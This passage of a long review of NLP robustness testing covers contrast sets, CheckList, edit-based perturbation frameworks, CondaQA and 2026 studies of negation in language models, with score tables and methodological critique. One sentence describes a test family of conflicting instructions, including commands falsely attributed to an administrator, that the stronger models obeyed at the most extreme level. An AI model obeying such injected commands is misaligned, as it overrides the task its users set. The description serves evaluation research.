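The DROP scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. For the consistency score on DROP, an answer counted as correct if its F1 was above 0.8.

The IMDb figures also reveal what kind of mistake the model made. There are two labels and the edit always flips the gold label, so a model that gets exactly one of the two reviews right must have given both the same answer. The model, a version of BERT, was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews. These add up to 22%, which is almost exactly the share of pairs it failed, so it hardly ever got both wrong. Nearly all its failures were therefore missed changes: the gold label moved and the answer didn't. (This assumes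 that both accuracy figures come from the same reviews.)

The parser was worse, with a consistency of 17.3%. Tossing a coin for each sentence would give 25%, since there are two plausible places to attach the phrase. The parser got exactly one sentence right in about three quarters of the pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on the words before the noun phrase, such as "demanded talks with", and ignored what came after. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard parsing test, where ambiguities like this are a small part of the total. Even before the edits, these sentences were difficult for the parser, which was right on 64.7% of the originals, compared with about 79% for prepositions in general.

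On BoolQ, by contrast, the model's mistakes were concentrated in a minority of the passages. The sets average almost six questions each, including the original, so mistakes scattered at random would have given a consistency of about 17%. The actual consistency was 59.0%, though with only 70 sets that figure could easily be off by ten points.

### Are the edited examples just harder?

A lower score on edited examples could mean that the experts wrote difficult or badly labeled ones. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions for four of the datasets. Nobody answered edits they had written. This report has not yet described three of the four datasets. The task in PERSPECTRUM is to decide whether an argument supports or opposes a claim. The task in ROPES is to apply a cause described in one passage to a situation described in another. Quoref's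 questions are about people and things that a passage refers to indirectly, often by a pronoun.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | Model, original | Model, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 85.7 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 70.5 | 55.4 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 47.7 | 32.5 |

This answers the objection fairly well for IMDb and ROPES, where people lost 0.4 and 3 points and the models lost about 10 and 15. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of the model's drop probably comes from harder questions. On PERSPECTRUM, both people and the model lost little. The human figures are uncertain by several points because they come from samples of around 100.

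There are no human scores for DROP, the dataset with the largest decline. The objection is also most plausible for DROP, because adding a reasoning step should make a question harder. But the breakdown by edit type suggests that the added steps were not the main problem.

### Scores by edit type

For two datasets, the researchers recorded which type of edit produced each example.

| Dataset | Edit type | Share of edits | Model's score on edited examples |
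|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Added reasoning steps | 38% | 67.5 |
| DROP | Inverted meaning | 37% | 53.2 |
| DROP | Reordered events | 25% | 47.3 |
| MATRES | Order in the text | 49% | 66.5 |
| MATRES | Verb tense | 31% | 61.8 |
| MATRES | Time conjunction | 24% | 60.0 |
| MATRES | Other | 10% | 61.8 |

(The MATRES shares add up to more than 100% because some examples have several edits.)

On DROP, the model did best on the questions with extra steps and worst on the reordered events, with a gap of 20 points between them. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that relies on patterns in the data, because the experts took the added steps from common question patterns, and the reordering removed a regularity the model could exploit. But the DROP breakdown covers only 100 edits, 25 of them reorderings, so the gap is suggestive at best.

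The 6.5-point gap on MATRES could easily be due to chance, since only about 200 edits changed the order in the text and about 100 changed a conjunction. The two types of edit also differ in what they require. Changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career, while moving the original clause to the front of the sentence leaves the order of events unchanged.

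Still, Gardner and colleagues recommend recording the edit type from the start. An overall score of 54.2 on DROP does not show where the model goes wrong, and sorting errors into categories afterwards can be biased.

### What a good score can't establish

The researchers write that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". If a model gets an edited example wrong, and the label is right, then the model's decision boundary is wrong near that example. A model that gets every example in the set right may still be wrong about other similar examples, because experts label only one to five out of an enormous number.

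This also follows from the definition of consistency, because adding another member to a set can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. With more edits per review, the 77.8% for film reviews could therefore only stay the same or fall.

In practice, the limit depends on the edit types the experts thought of. A parser with a perfect score on the prepositional phrases might still fail on other ambiguities, such as whether "old" in "old men and women" describes the women. A model can also answer correctly without using the intended ability. If it learned in training that George Washington never lived in the White House, it can answer the edited BoolQ question without the passage.

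Ordinary test sets and adversarial examples have the same limitation. But people are more likely to make the mistake with contrast sets, because passing a test designed to expose shortcuts looks like proof that a model doesn't use them.

### Later models on the 2020 sets

The 2020 scores are outdated because they describe models trained on a single task each, which general-purpose models have since replaced. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) found that open models such as Llama 2 and Tülu 2, with 13 billion parameters each, still had much lower consistency than accuracy on the contrast sets.

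The most recent scores on the original sets appear to be in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), a collection of tests based on the requirements of the EU's AI Act. It tests eleven models on edited examples from BoolQ and IMDb. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 86.7% of the BoolQ questions and 98.5% of the film reviews, compared with 71.1% and 84.2% for the specialized models of 2020. The comparison is loose, because these figures measure accuracy, not consistency, and in the BoolQ test the model first sees the original question with its answer. But GPT-4 Turbo's score on the film reviews leaves little room for improvement.

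The weaker models' scores are difficult to interpret. Llama 3-70B got 80% on BoolQ but only 54% on the reviews, and Mistral-7B got 12% on the reviews, where guessing would give about 50%. It's hard to believe that Llama 3-70B is worse than BERT at recognizing a positive review. The prompt or how answers were extracted may explain the low scores. COMPL-AI's current software still includes both sets, alongside far harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam.

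### Similar tests in 2026

Two tests also group closely related questions into families and score each family as a whole. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) introduces CRTBench, which has 350 logic questions with four edited versions each. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 families of four questions that are easy for people, more than half of them about images.

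| Test | Model | Accuracy on single questions | Whole families correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRTBench | GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| CRTBench | GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| CRTBench | o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |

For CRTBench, single-question accuracy refers to the unedited questions, and both GPT-5.4 models had reasoning switched off. The gap between the columns is as large for GPT-5.4-mini as for some models from 2020, but the errors differ. Most of CRTBench's edits preserve the answer, such as replacing "if it is raining, then the ground is wet" with the equivalent "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". With this edit, GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and edited versions right in only 72.4% of cases,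 compared with 94.6% when an added negation reversed the answer. So it mainly changed answers it should have kept, whereas BERT's error was to give the same answer after an edit had changed the correct one.

On CRTBench, GPT-5.4's overall consistency stayed at 86.6% when its reasoning was turned up, despite large changes on some question types. Consistency on nested negations rose from 50% to 94%. On quantifier questions it fell from 92% to 20%, because the model kept replying that the answer could not be determined. Gu and Chen count all of those replies as mistakes. They generated the questions from templates and checked the labels themselves, without measuring agreement between annotators.

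In Humanity's First Exam, a model passes a family of four questions only if all 16 of its answers are correct, four per question. This is stricter than the consistency metric of Gardner and colleagues, who asked each question once. By their metric, Claude Fable 5.2 would score between 73.7% and 93.4%, and GPT-6.2 Astra at least 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues also kept a question only if at least one of seven existing models had failed it, which the 2020 researchers had advised against. The scores therefore understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. The models in the table came out later and weren't used in the selection, but models tend to share weaknesses. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 tested models failed on the same version of the question, while few failed on the other three versions.

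Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and on families without images the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%. In about 8% of wrong answers, however, the model still accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, overlooking the changed detail.

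## CheckList and its tests by capability

Contrast sets start from existing test examples, so they mostly stay close to what a dataset already contains. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that starts instead from a list of abilities a language model needs and involves writing tests for each one. Wu and Ribeiro built Polyjuice a year later.

### The matrix

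CheckList borrows behavioral testing from software engineering. The tester looks only at inputs and outputs, so the method also works on commercial systems whose internals are secret. The tester fills in a matrix whose rows are capabilities and whose columns are three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities such as people and places, fairness, the order of events in time, negation, coreference (what a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic.

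| Test type | What the tester does | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple labeled examples | The correct label | "This was a good flight" is positive |
| Invariance | Makes a label-preserving edit | The answer stays the same | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline |
| Directional expectation | Makes an edit with a known effect | The answer moves in a given direction or to a given label | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet |

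Only directional tests use edits that are expected to change the model's output, and that change isn't always a new label. Adding "You are lame" to an angry tweet leaves it negative, so the model fails only if its sentiment score for the tweet rises by more than 0.1. Other directional tests do specify a label. If two questions ask for the population of England, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one makes them non-duplicates, so this is a label-flipping edit.

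Invariance tests compare a model's answers with each other, so they don't need gold labels. The researchers could therefore run them on unlabeled tweets. But a model can pass by giving the same wrong answer twice.

Part of the matrix for Google's sentiment service shows why the columns matter. The figures are failure rates in percent.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
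|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0 | 16.2 | 34.6 |
| Named entities | 0.0 | 20.8 | – |
| Negation | 76.4 | – | – |

The service made no mistakes on simple sentences with names in them, but changing a place name in a real tweet changed its answer 20.8% of the time.

### One test, step by step

The 76.4% for negation comes from a test that grew out of one sentence, "I didn't love the food." The tester first replaces the words that can vary with slots, which gives the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Each slot then gets a word list:

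| Slot | First entries in the list |
|---|---|
| NEGATION | didn't, can't say I |
| POS_VERB | love, like |
| THING | food, flight, service |

A program generates every combination of one entry from each list. These entries give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service", and three lists of ten would give 1,000. The tester labels the template negative once, and that label applies to every sentence generated from it. The sentiment tests that Ribeiro and colleagues released have 500 cases each. The failure rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of cases, so a rate of 76.4% on 500 cases would mean that the service did not classify 382 sentences as negative.

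The software can use RoBERTa to lengthen the word lists by filling a gap in a sentence. For "I really ___ the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". Somebody has to remove "regret" from the list of positive verbs, because one bad entry in a list of ten would mislabel a tenth of the cases.

A model can fail this test for reasons other than misunderstanding negation. Google's service also got 15% of plainly positive or negative sentences without negation wrong, and the test doesn't compare each sentence with its version without the negation. In their conference talk, Ribeiro and colleagues warned against assuming that a model which fails a test lacks the ability in the test's name. Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit would better show whether negation caused the failure. The CheckList software includes an edit that turns "John is a man" into "John is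 not a man", but all the negation tests in the paper are minimum functionality tests.

### Sentiment models in 2019 and 2020

The researchers tested the services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on sentences from film reviews. The table gives the failure rates on four further negation tests and, in the first row, on neutral sentences without negation.

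| Test | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no negation | "The company is Australian." | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated neutral | "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| Negated negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
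| Neutral words after the negation | "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

For "not poor" and "it wasn't", the researchers accepted either "positive" or "neutral", so a model failed only by answering "negative". The commercial services almost always gave that answer when the negation came at the end. They seem to have responded to "awful" but not to the "it wasn't" that cancels it.

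BERT and RoBERTa did very badly on the neutral sentences, with or without "not", because their training data had only two labels, positive and negative. (The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds.) The two models' failure rates of 98.4% and 95.4% are therefore weak evidence about negation. The commercial services' results are more informative. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on the plain sentences but failed 40.4% of the negated ones, and Amazon's failure rate went from 4.8% to 74.2%. The two sets use different sentences, but gaps that large suggest that "not" itself affected the answers.

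An ordinary test set would have hidden most of this. About 18% of the film-review test sentences contain a negation, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that BERT labeled 91.5% of those correctly and RoBERTa 93.9%. Many of these sentences probably contain other clues to the sentiment, so a model can get them right without working out what the negation applies to.

The systems also had trouble with sentences contrasting a past opinion with a present one, not just with negation. On sentences such as "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it", failure rates ran from 11.0% for RoBERTa to 42.2% for Amazon's service. The two research models beat the commercial services on almost every test that didn't require "neutral" as an answer, even though the research models were trained on film reviews and the companies advertised their services for social media.

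Like the 2020 scores on contrast sets, these rates are now history, and current models' handling of negation needs separate tests.

### Duplicate questions

BERT and RoBERTa each answered about 91% of the standard test set for duplicate questions correctly, above the human score. On CheckList, their failure rates were often far above the 50% expected from guessing.

| Test | Example pair | Correct answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
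|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added modifier | "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" / "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" | Not duplicates | 78.4 | 78.0 |
| Antonym with "less" | "How can I become more optimistic?" / "How can I become less pessimistic?" | Duplicates | 69.4 | 100.0 |
| Simple negation | How to become someone "who is not biased" / how to become "a biased person" | Not duplicates | 18.6 | 0.0 |
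| Negated antonym | How to become "a positive person" / how to become someone "who is not negative" | Duplicates | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Before and after a time | "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" / "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" | Not duplicates | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Before and after an event | Someone's life before becoming an agent / after becoming an agent | Not duplicates | 100.0 | 0.0 |

RoBERTa never failed the simple negation test, but it failed 88.6% of the negated antonyms. A crude rule that treats two questions as different if only one of them contains "not" would also pass the simple test every time and fail the negated antonyms. RoBERTa's perfect score on the simple test therefore doesn't show that it understood "not".

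The label for the negated antonyms is disputable, though. A person who is not negative may be neither positive nor negative, and in the sentiment tests the researchers accepted "neutral" for "The food is not poor", so a careful reader might also call these two questions different. Errors on the pair about optimism and pessimism are harder to excuse, and RoBERTa got every case of that kind wrong.

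The last two rows involve the same swap of "before" and "after", but RoBERTa failed about a third of the time with one template and never with the other. Testing with a single template can therefore misrepresent how well a model handles time.

### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether other people could find bugs with the method, starting with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service. The team already tested the service on public benchmarks, in-house benchmarks (including one for negation) and examples from past bugs. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of about 30 tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs it hadn't known about. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since there was no comparison group, the paper gives no count of the bugs, and Ribeiro also worked for Microsoft.

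The second study was a controlled experiment. Eighteen people with at least a graduate course in language processing, or equivalent experience, spent two hours testing the BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six got no further guidance, six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and six got the descriptions and the template software. All eighteen wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table shows averages per person.

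| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

A bug here is a failure that the participant rated as at least worth investigating and fixing. Someone who had written none of the tests rated the failures again and reached nearly the same totals, which suggests that participants did not overrate their own findings.

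Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of capabilities. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40, but the number of bugs found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2. That rise is small compared with the differences between participants, and with six people per group it could be chance.

### What the rows and templates leave out

The unaided group's tests covered only robustness, vocabulary, taxonomy and a few cases of semantic roles. They left out negation and the order of events, where the model failed some tests almost every time. Together, the people with the list covered all the capabilities.

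But none of the list's ten rows covers numbers or quantifiers, so someone who follows it closely might never change "two" to "three". The researchers describe the list as a starting point, and the Microsoft team added to it. One of the new capabilities was sentiment that depends on expectations, as in "There was no AC" about a place that should have had air conditioning.

Templates are limited in a different way, because every case from one template has the same structure. The template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" could produce thousands of sentences, but never "I wish it was good", another of the Microsoft team's ideas, which implies a negation but contains no negating word. Five hundred cases from one template are therefore much weaker evidence than 500 sentences from different people.

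A template's average failure rate can also hide how much the rate depends on the words that fill the template. In a reading comprehension test, BERT read sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who the doctor was. It wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of cases. When the woman wasn't the doctor, it wrongly chose her in only 3.2%. The average of the two, about 46%, would look like guessing, although the model was relying on a stereotype.

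One could also object that template sentences are unnaturally short and simple, and that models fail on them because they saw nothing similar in training. In their talk, Ribeiro and colleagues concede that this explains some failures, but reply that no training set covers everything people write. Their reply seems right for "The food is not poor", which a customer might well write, but is less convincing for the sentence about the pilot and the Tuesday.

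### Capability tests in 2026

Recent test suites differ in how they choose which capabilities to test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) also has ten capabilities, but derives them from three applications. It includes a behavior only if it can be observed in at least one application, can be measured, and can differ between models. One of the ten is whether a model writes out a whole file without abbreviating it. *GardenBench* (2026) has 102 tests in 11 suites, and its designers dropped sound tasks such as recognizing a song because few current models can process audio files. Both choices are practical, but they make coverage depend on what is easy to test.

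Invariance testing is still in use. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) describes a study that gave such exams to 60 models and then asked the best ones edited versions of the questions. (Not everything with the name is related: in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025), a checklist is a set of yes/no questions for grading a model's output.)

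*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) presents the framework closest to CheckList's edit-based tests. It applies seven families of edits to 100 grade-school math problems. Six families keep the answer, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should refuse or point out the difficulty. Most of the families have five levels of severity, whereas CheckList's invariance tests have only one. A language model wrote 5,673 candidates, and automatic checks, partly done by language models, accepted 4,473 of them.

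Golsefid defines a model's *collapse point* in a family as the first level k at which

accuracy at level k < 0.8 × accuracy on the unedited problems

For o4-mini, which got 98% of the unedited problems right, the threshold is about 78%. The table shows the collapse points, with a dash where accuracy never fell that far.

| Edit family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
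| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typos and other noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding with on-topic material | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable problems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

All four are older or smaller models, yet the two stronger ones handled every edit to the wording, layout and surrounding text. They failed badly only on unanswerable problems and the most extreme conflicting instructions, such as commands falsely attributed to an administrator. The framework counts obeying an explicit instruction to override the task as a mistake, though this is debatable.

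The five levels of unanswerable problems are different kinds of problem, so the level number doesn't measure severity. The models flagged 92% to 95% of problems that lacked essential information. Three of them flagged only 7% or 8% of problems with an impossible premise and otherwise did the arithmetic as usual. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at math, flagged 47%. The prompts asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, although it didn't stop the models from objecting to missing information. GPT-4o mini graded all these responses, including its own, and nobody checked its grades against human ones.

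No family in the framework changes one correct answer into another, for example by changing a quantity in the problem. The automatic checks require the six answer-preserving families, which make up 91% of the tests, to keep the original numbers. Because the problems come from a public test set, a model that had memorized the answers could do well on all six families, and only the unanswerable problems would reveal the memorization.

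## Negated questions put to language models

Adding "not" is the simplest edit that replaces one correct answer with another. Changing "The shop is open" to "The shop is not open" changes the answer to "Is the shop open?" from yes to no. In natural language inference, negating a hypothesis swaps entailment and contradiction only if the negation covers the whole claim. If it applies to only part of the sentence, the label can stay the same. The premise "Two dogs are running in a park" entails "Two dogs are outdoors" and contradicts "Two dogs are not outdoors", but it still entails "Two dogs, not two cats, are outdoors".

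### Scope and forms

The *scope* of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. These two sentences use almost the same words but differ in scope:

- The museum that does not charge for entry opens on Sundays.
- The museum that charges for entry does not open on Sundays.

The answer to "Does the museum open on Sundays?" changes from yes in the first text to no in the second, and the answer to "Does the museum charge for entry?" changes from no to yes. A model that answered "no" whenever a text contained "not" would get two of these four answers right, which is no better than guessing.

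Negation also has many forms, and they aren't interchangeable. The table shows how several of them affect the answer to "Was the customer happy?"

| Form | Sentence | Answer | Compared with plain "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" | The customer was **not** happy | No | – |
| "No" | **No** customer was happy | No | Covers every customer |
| "Never" | The customer was **never** happy | No | Covers every occasion |
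| Prefix | The customer was **un**happy | No | Also rules out indifference |
| Double negation | The customer was **not un**happy | Unclear | The customer may have been indifferent |
| "Not" in another clause | The customer who did **not** complain was happy | Yes | Applies to the complaint |

The taxonomy in *From No to Know* (2025) lists "un-", "in-", "dis-" and "non-" as the common English negative prefixes. "Not unhappy" is weaker than "happy", just as "not negative" in CheckList's duplicate questions is weaker than "positive", but "not invalid" means "valid".

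### CondaQA's three edits

*CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) compared whole passages with and without a negation, whereas CheckList's negation templates tested single sentences. The original passages came from Wikipedia and contained over 200 different negation expressions, including "nobody", "involuntarily" and "in the absence of". A crowd worker chose a passage, edited it in three ways and wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implied. The worker then answered each question for all four versions of the passage. This produced 14,182 questions with answers, and nearly all the answers were "yes", "no" or "don't know".

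| Edit | What it does | Example | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Keeps the meaning | "Uncommon" becomes "rare" | None intended |
| Scope | Changes what the negation applies to | A ban on selling and transporting alcohol becomes a ban on selling it only | 70.6% |
| Affirmative | Removes the negation | "Botham did not bat again" would become "Botham batted again" | 77.7% |

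The scope edits did not always change the scope of the negation. In a sentence about a narrator whom Sunni scholars trust and Shia scholars reject, one worker swapped "Sunni" and "Shia". This changes the answers, but the negative word "reject" still applies to the same thing.

The best model was UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering system that Ravichander and colleagues trained further on CondaQA. It answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 92% for people. It was right on all four versions of the passage for 42% of the questions, compared with 82% for people. On pairs of the original passage and one edited version, it got both right for 73% of the paraphrases, 56% of the scope edits and 57% of the affirmative edits.

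Paraphrases are easier to pass because the answer stays the same. Always giving the most common answer, "no", would pass 51.5% of the paraphrase pairs but only 8.7% of the affirmative pairs. A comparison within the scope edits is more informative, and it shows that the model often missed changes in the answer. When the model was right about the original passage, it was also right about 91% of the scope edits that preserved the answer, but only 63% of those that changed it.

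These models are outdated, but the dataset is still in use, for instance as the main test in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025).

### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

A much larger test from October 2026 covers more recent models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, took questions from six existing benchmarks and negated each one by rule. Two of the benchmarks ask for facts, two require reasoning about invented people and places, and two are about images. Each question could have up to four negated versions:

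- What is **not** the capital of India?
- What **isn't** the capital of India?
- What is **never** the capital of India?
- What is **by no means** the capital of India?

The rules had to put the negation in the right place. The negated version of "What is the color of the clean shirt?" is "What is not the color of the clean shirt?", because "What is the color of the shirt that is not clean?" would be about a different shirt.

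The rules produced 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models in the test, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning and negated the whole of the original. This removed 17% of the pairs and left 105,048. Most of the rejected questions failed the last of these checks, and 84% of those contained "never", which is a stronger condition than "not" because it adds a claim about time. For example, New Delhi is the capital of India now but hasn't always been.

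Yoon and colleagues apply three measures in a fixed order, each only to the cases that passed the one before:

1. Did the model answer the original question correctly?
2. If so, did it give a different answer to the negated question?
3. If so, was the new answer the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks for a capital?

Starting with the original question matters, because a model that doesn't know the capital of Spain can't show whether it would avoid naming it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 54.3% of the original questions correctly, changed its answer in 60.3% of those cases, and gave an answer of the right kind in 95.3% of the cases where it changed. Out of 1,000 pairs, that would be about 543 correct original answers, of which 216 stayed the same after the negation and 327 changed. About 312 of the changed answers would be of the right kind. (These counts are approximate,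 because the percentages are averages over the six benchmarks.)

The table gives the results for six of the eight models, as percentages.

| Model | Original question correct | Same answer after negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8 | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2 | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
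| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6 | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3 | 71.1 | 87.2 |

When the questions were negated, all eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Knowing more facts didn't reliably prevent this. GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than Gemma 3-27B but repeated itself more often. When the models changed their answer, the new one was rarely irrelevant.

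The six open models were more likely to repeat an answer they were confident in, though the strength of the link varied from model to model. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the words of its original answer, and they did not measure it for the other models. One might expect the opposite result, since a model that assigns a high probability to Madrid should be able to rule it out easily.

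Models also favored certain answers to negated questions. Suppose a model tends to reply "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of a country. That answer is correct for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the model changed its answer less often when the original answer was the one it favored.

### Is it a fair question?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and it isn't a sensible request for information because every city except Madrid is a correct answer. A person reading it in an email might assume a typing error, especially as "not" is one letter away from "now", and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. If models process the question as a typo too, some of their repeated answers are reasonable responses to what the user probably meant. Yoon and colleagues told the judge model not to reject a question merely for being unusual, and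 they report no human answers for comparison.

However, the same openness makes the question easy, because only one answer is wrong and the model has just given that answer to the question without the negation. "By no means" is also hard to explain as a typing error.

One of the six benchmarks provides a rough check because its items are unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", rather than strange questions that a model might reinterpret. If helpful guessing caused most of the repetition, models should repeat themselves less on these statements. But all eight repeated themselves more on them than on the other set of factual questions. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 49% on the statements and 34% on the questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was 56% on the statements and 45% on the questions. The two sets cover different facts, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests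 that odd phrasing isn't the main cause.

This is therefore a fair test of whether "not" changes a model's answer, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users get wrong answers, because they usually write negations in more natural sentences, with context that makes the purpose clear.

### Shifts in the right direction that fall short

In May 2026, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues tested models with less peculiar wording in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They compared the scores that a model gave to two possible next words, here "frog" and "dog", rather than letting it answer freely. The six models were base models with about 7 billion parameters each, trained to predict text but not to act as chat assistants.

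Let Δ(P) be the score for "dog" minus the score for "frog" after prompt P, and write P₊ for the positive prompt and P₋ for the negated one. The model is right about the negated prompt if Δ(P₋) > 0. Zhou and colleagues also defined *sensitivity*, the share of pairs in which

Δ(P₋) > Δ(P₊)

This means the negation moved the scores toward "dog", whether or not "dog" scored higher than "frog". For example, if "frog" leads by 6 points after the positive prompt and by 1 point after the negated one, the pair counts toward sensitivity even though the wrong word still scores higher.

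| Measure | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on positive prompts | 91.8% to 96.5% |
| Accuracy on negated prompts | 45.2% to 57.6% |
| Sensitivity | 95.1% to 97.8% |

Accuracy on the negated prompts is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the sensitivity scores show that the models did not ignore "not". In almost every pair, the negation shifted the scores in the right direction. In about half of them, the shift was too small to change the preferred word, so it would not appear in a test that recorded only the final answer.

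Both measures have weaknesses. Sensitivity counts even a tiny shift, and accuracy depends on the particular words compared. For example, a model that ranks "cat" first, "frog" second and "dog" third would be counted as failing. In a later experiment, the researchers gave each prompt several right and wrong answers and compared their average scores, which greatly improved accuracy on the negated prompts. The 45% to 58% figures therefore partly reflect the choice of a single pair of words.

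### Two accounts of the failure

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next word. Both research groups traced what "not" changes in this process.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the middle layers handle negation correctly and later layers override the result. Given "not gas", for example, attention in the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B raises the score of "solid". They call this construction, because the model builds a representation of "not gas" instead of just lowering the scores of words for gases, which they call suppression. A judge model found signs of construction in over 80% of examples and signs of suppression in over 30%. The standard was lenient, since one related word among the top ten in any of nine layers was enough.

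Some later attention heads then promote words that often occur near the negated term, such as "frog" near "amphibian". When the researchers disabled attention from a certain layer onward, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They picked the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy, so these gains are somewhat inflated.

Yoon and colleagues argue that the negation process itself is too weak. After "not", the model retrieves less information about Madrid, keeps the information that the answer should be a city, and promotes a default answer such as Paris. It doesn't use its information about Madrid to determine what to exclude. When Gemma 3-12B changed its answer to the negated question, the share of one attention head's attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% in the original question to 9% in the negated one. When the model repeated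 its answer, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Artificially strengthening such changes cut the repetition rate in a set of failed cases from 100% to 58%.

This account doesn't fully explain the effect of confidence. If confident answers stay the same under negation because the model retrieves them more strongly, retrieval should be stronger in the failed cases. The researchers tested four models and didn't find stronger retrieval in those cases in any of them.

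The groups disagree about whether the failure comes from a competing process in the later layers or from weakness in the negation process itself. They also explain differently how the model finds an alternative. According to Zhou and colleagues, it works out what "not Y" could be, while according to Yoon and colleagues, it mostly defaults to a favored answer. Both accounts may be right about their own prompts, since "not a gas" leaves a definite set to construct, solids and liquids, whereas "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city. Disabling the later attention heads on the capital questions would compare the accounts directly.

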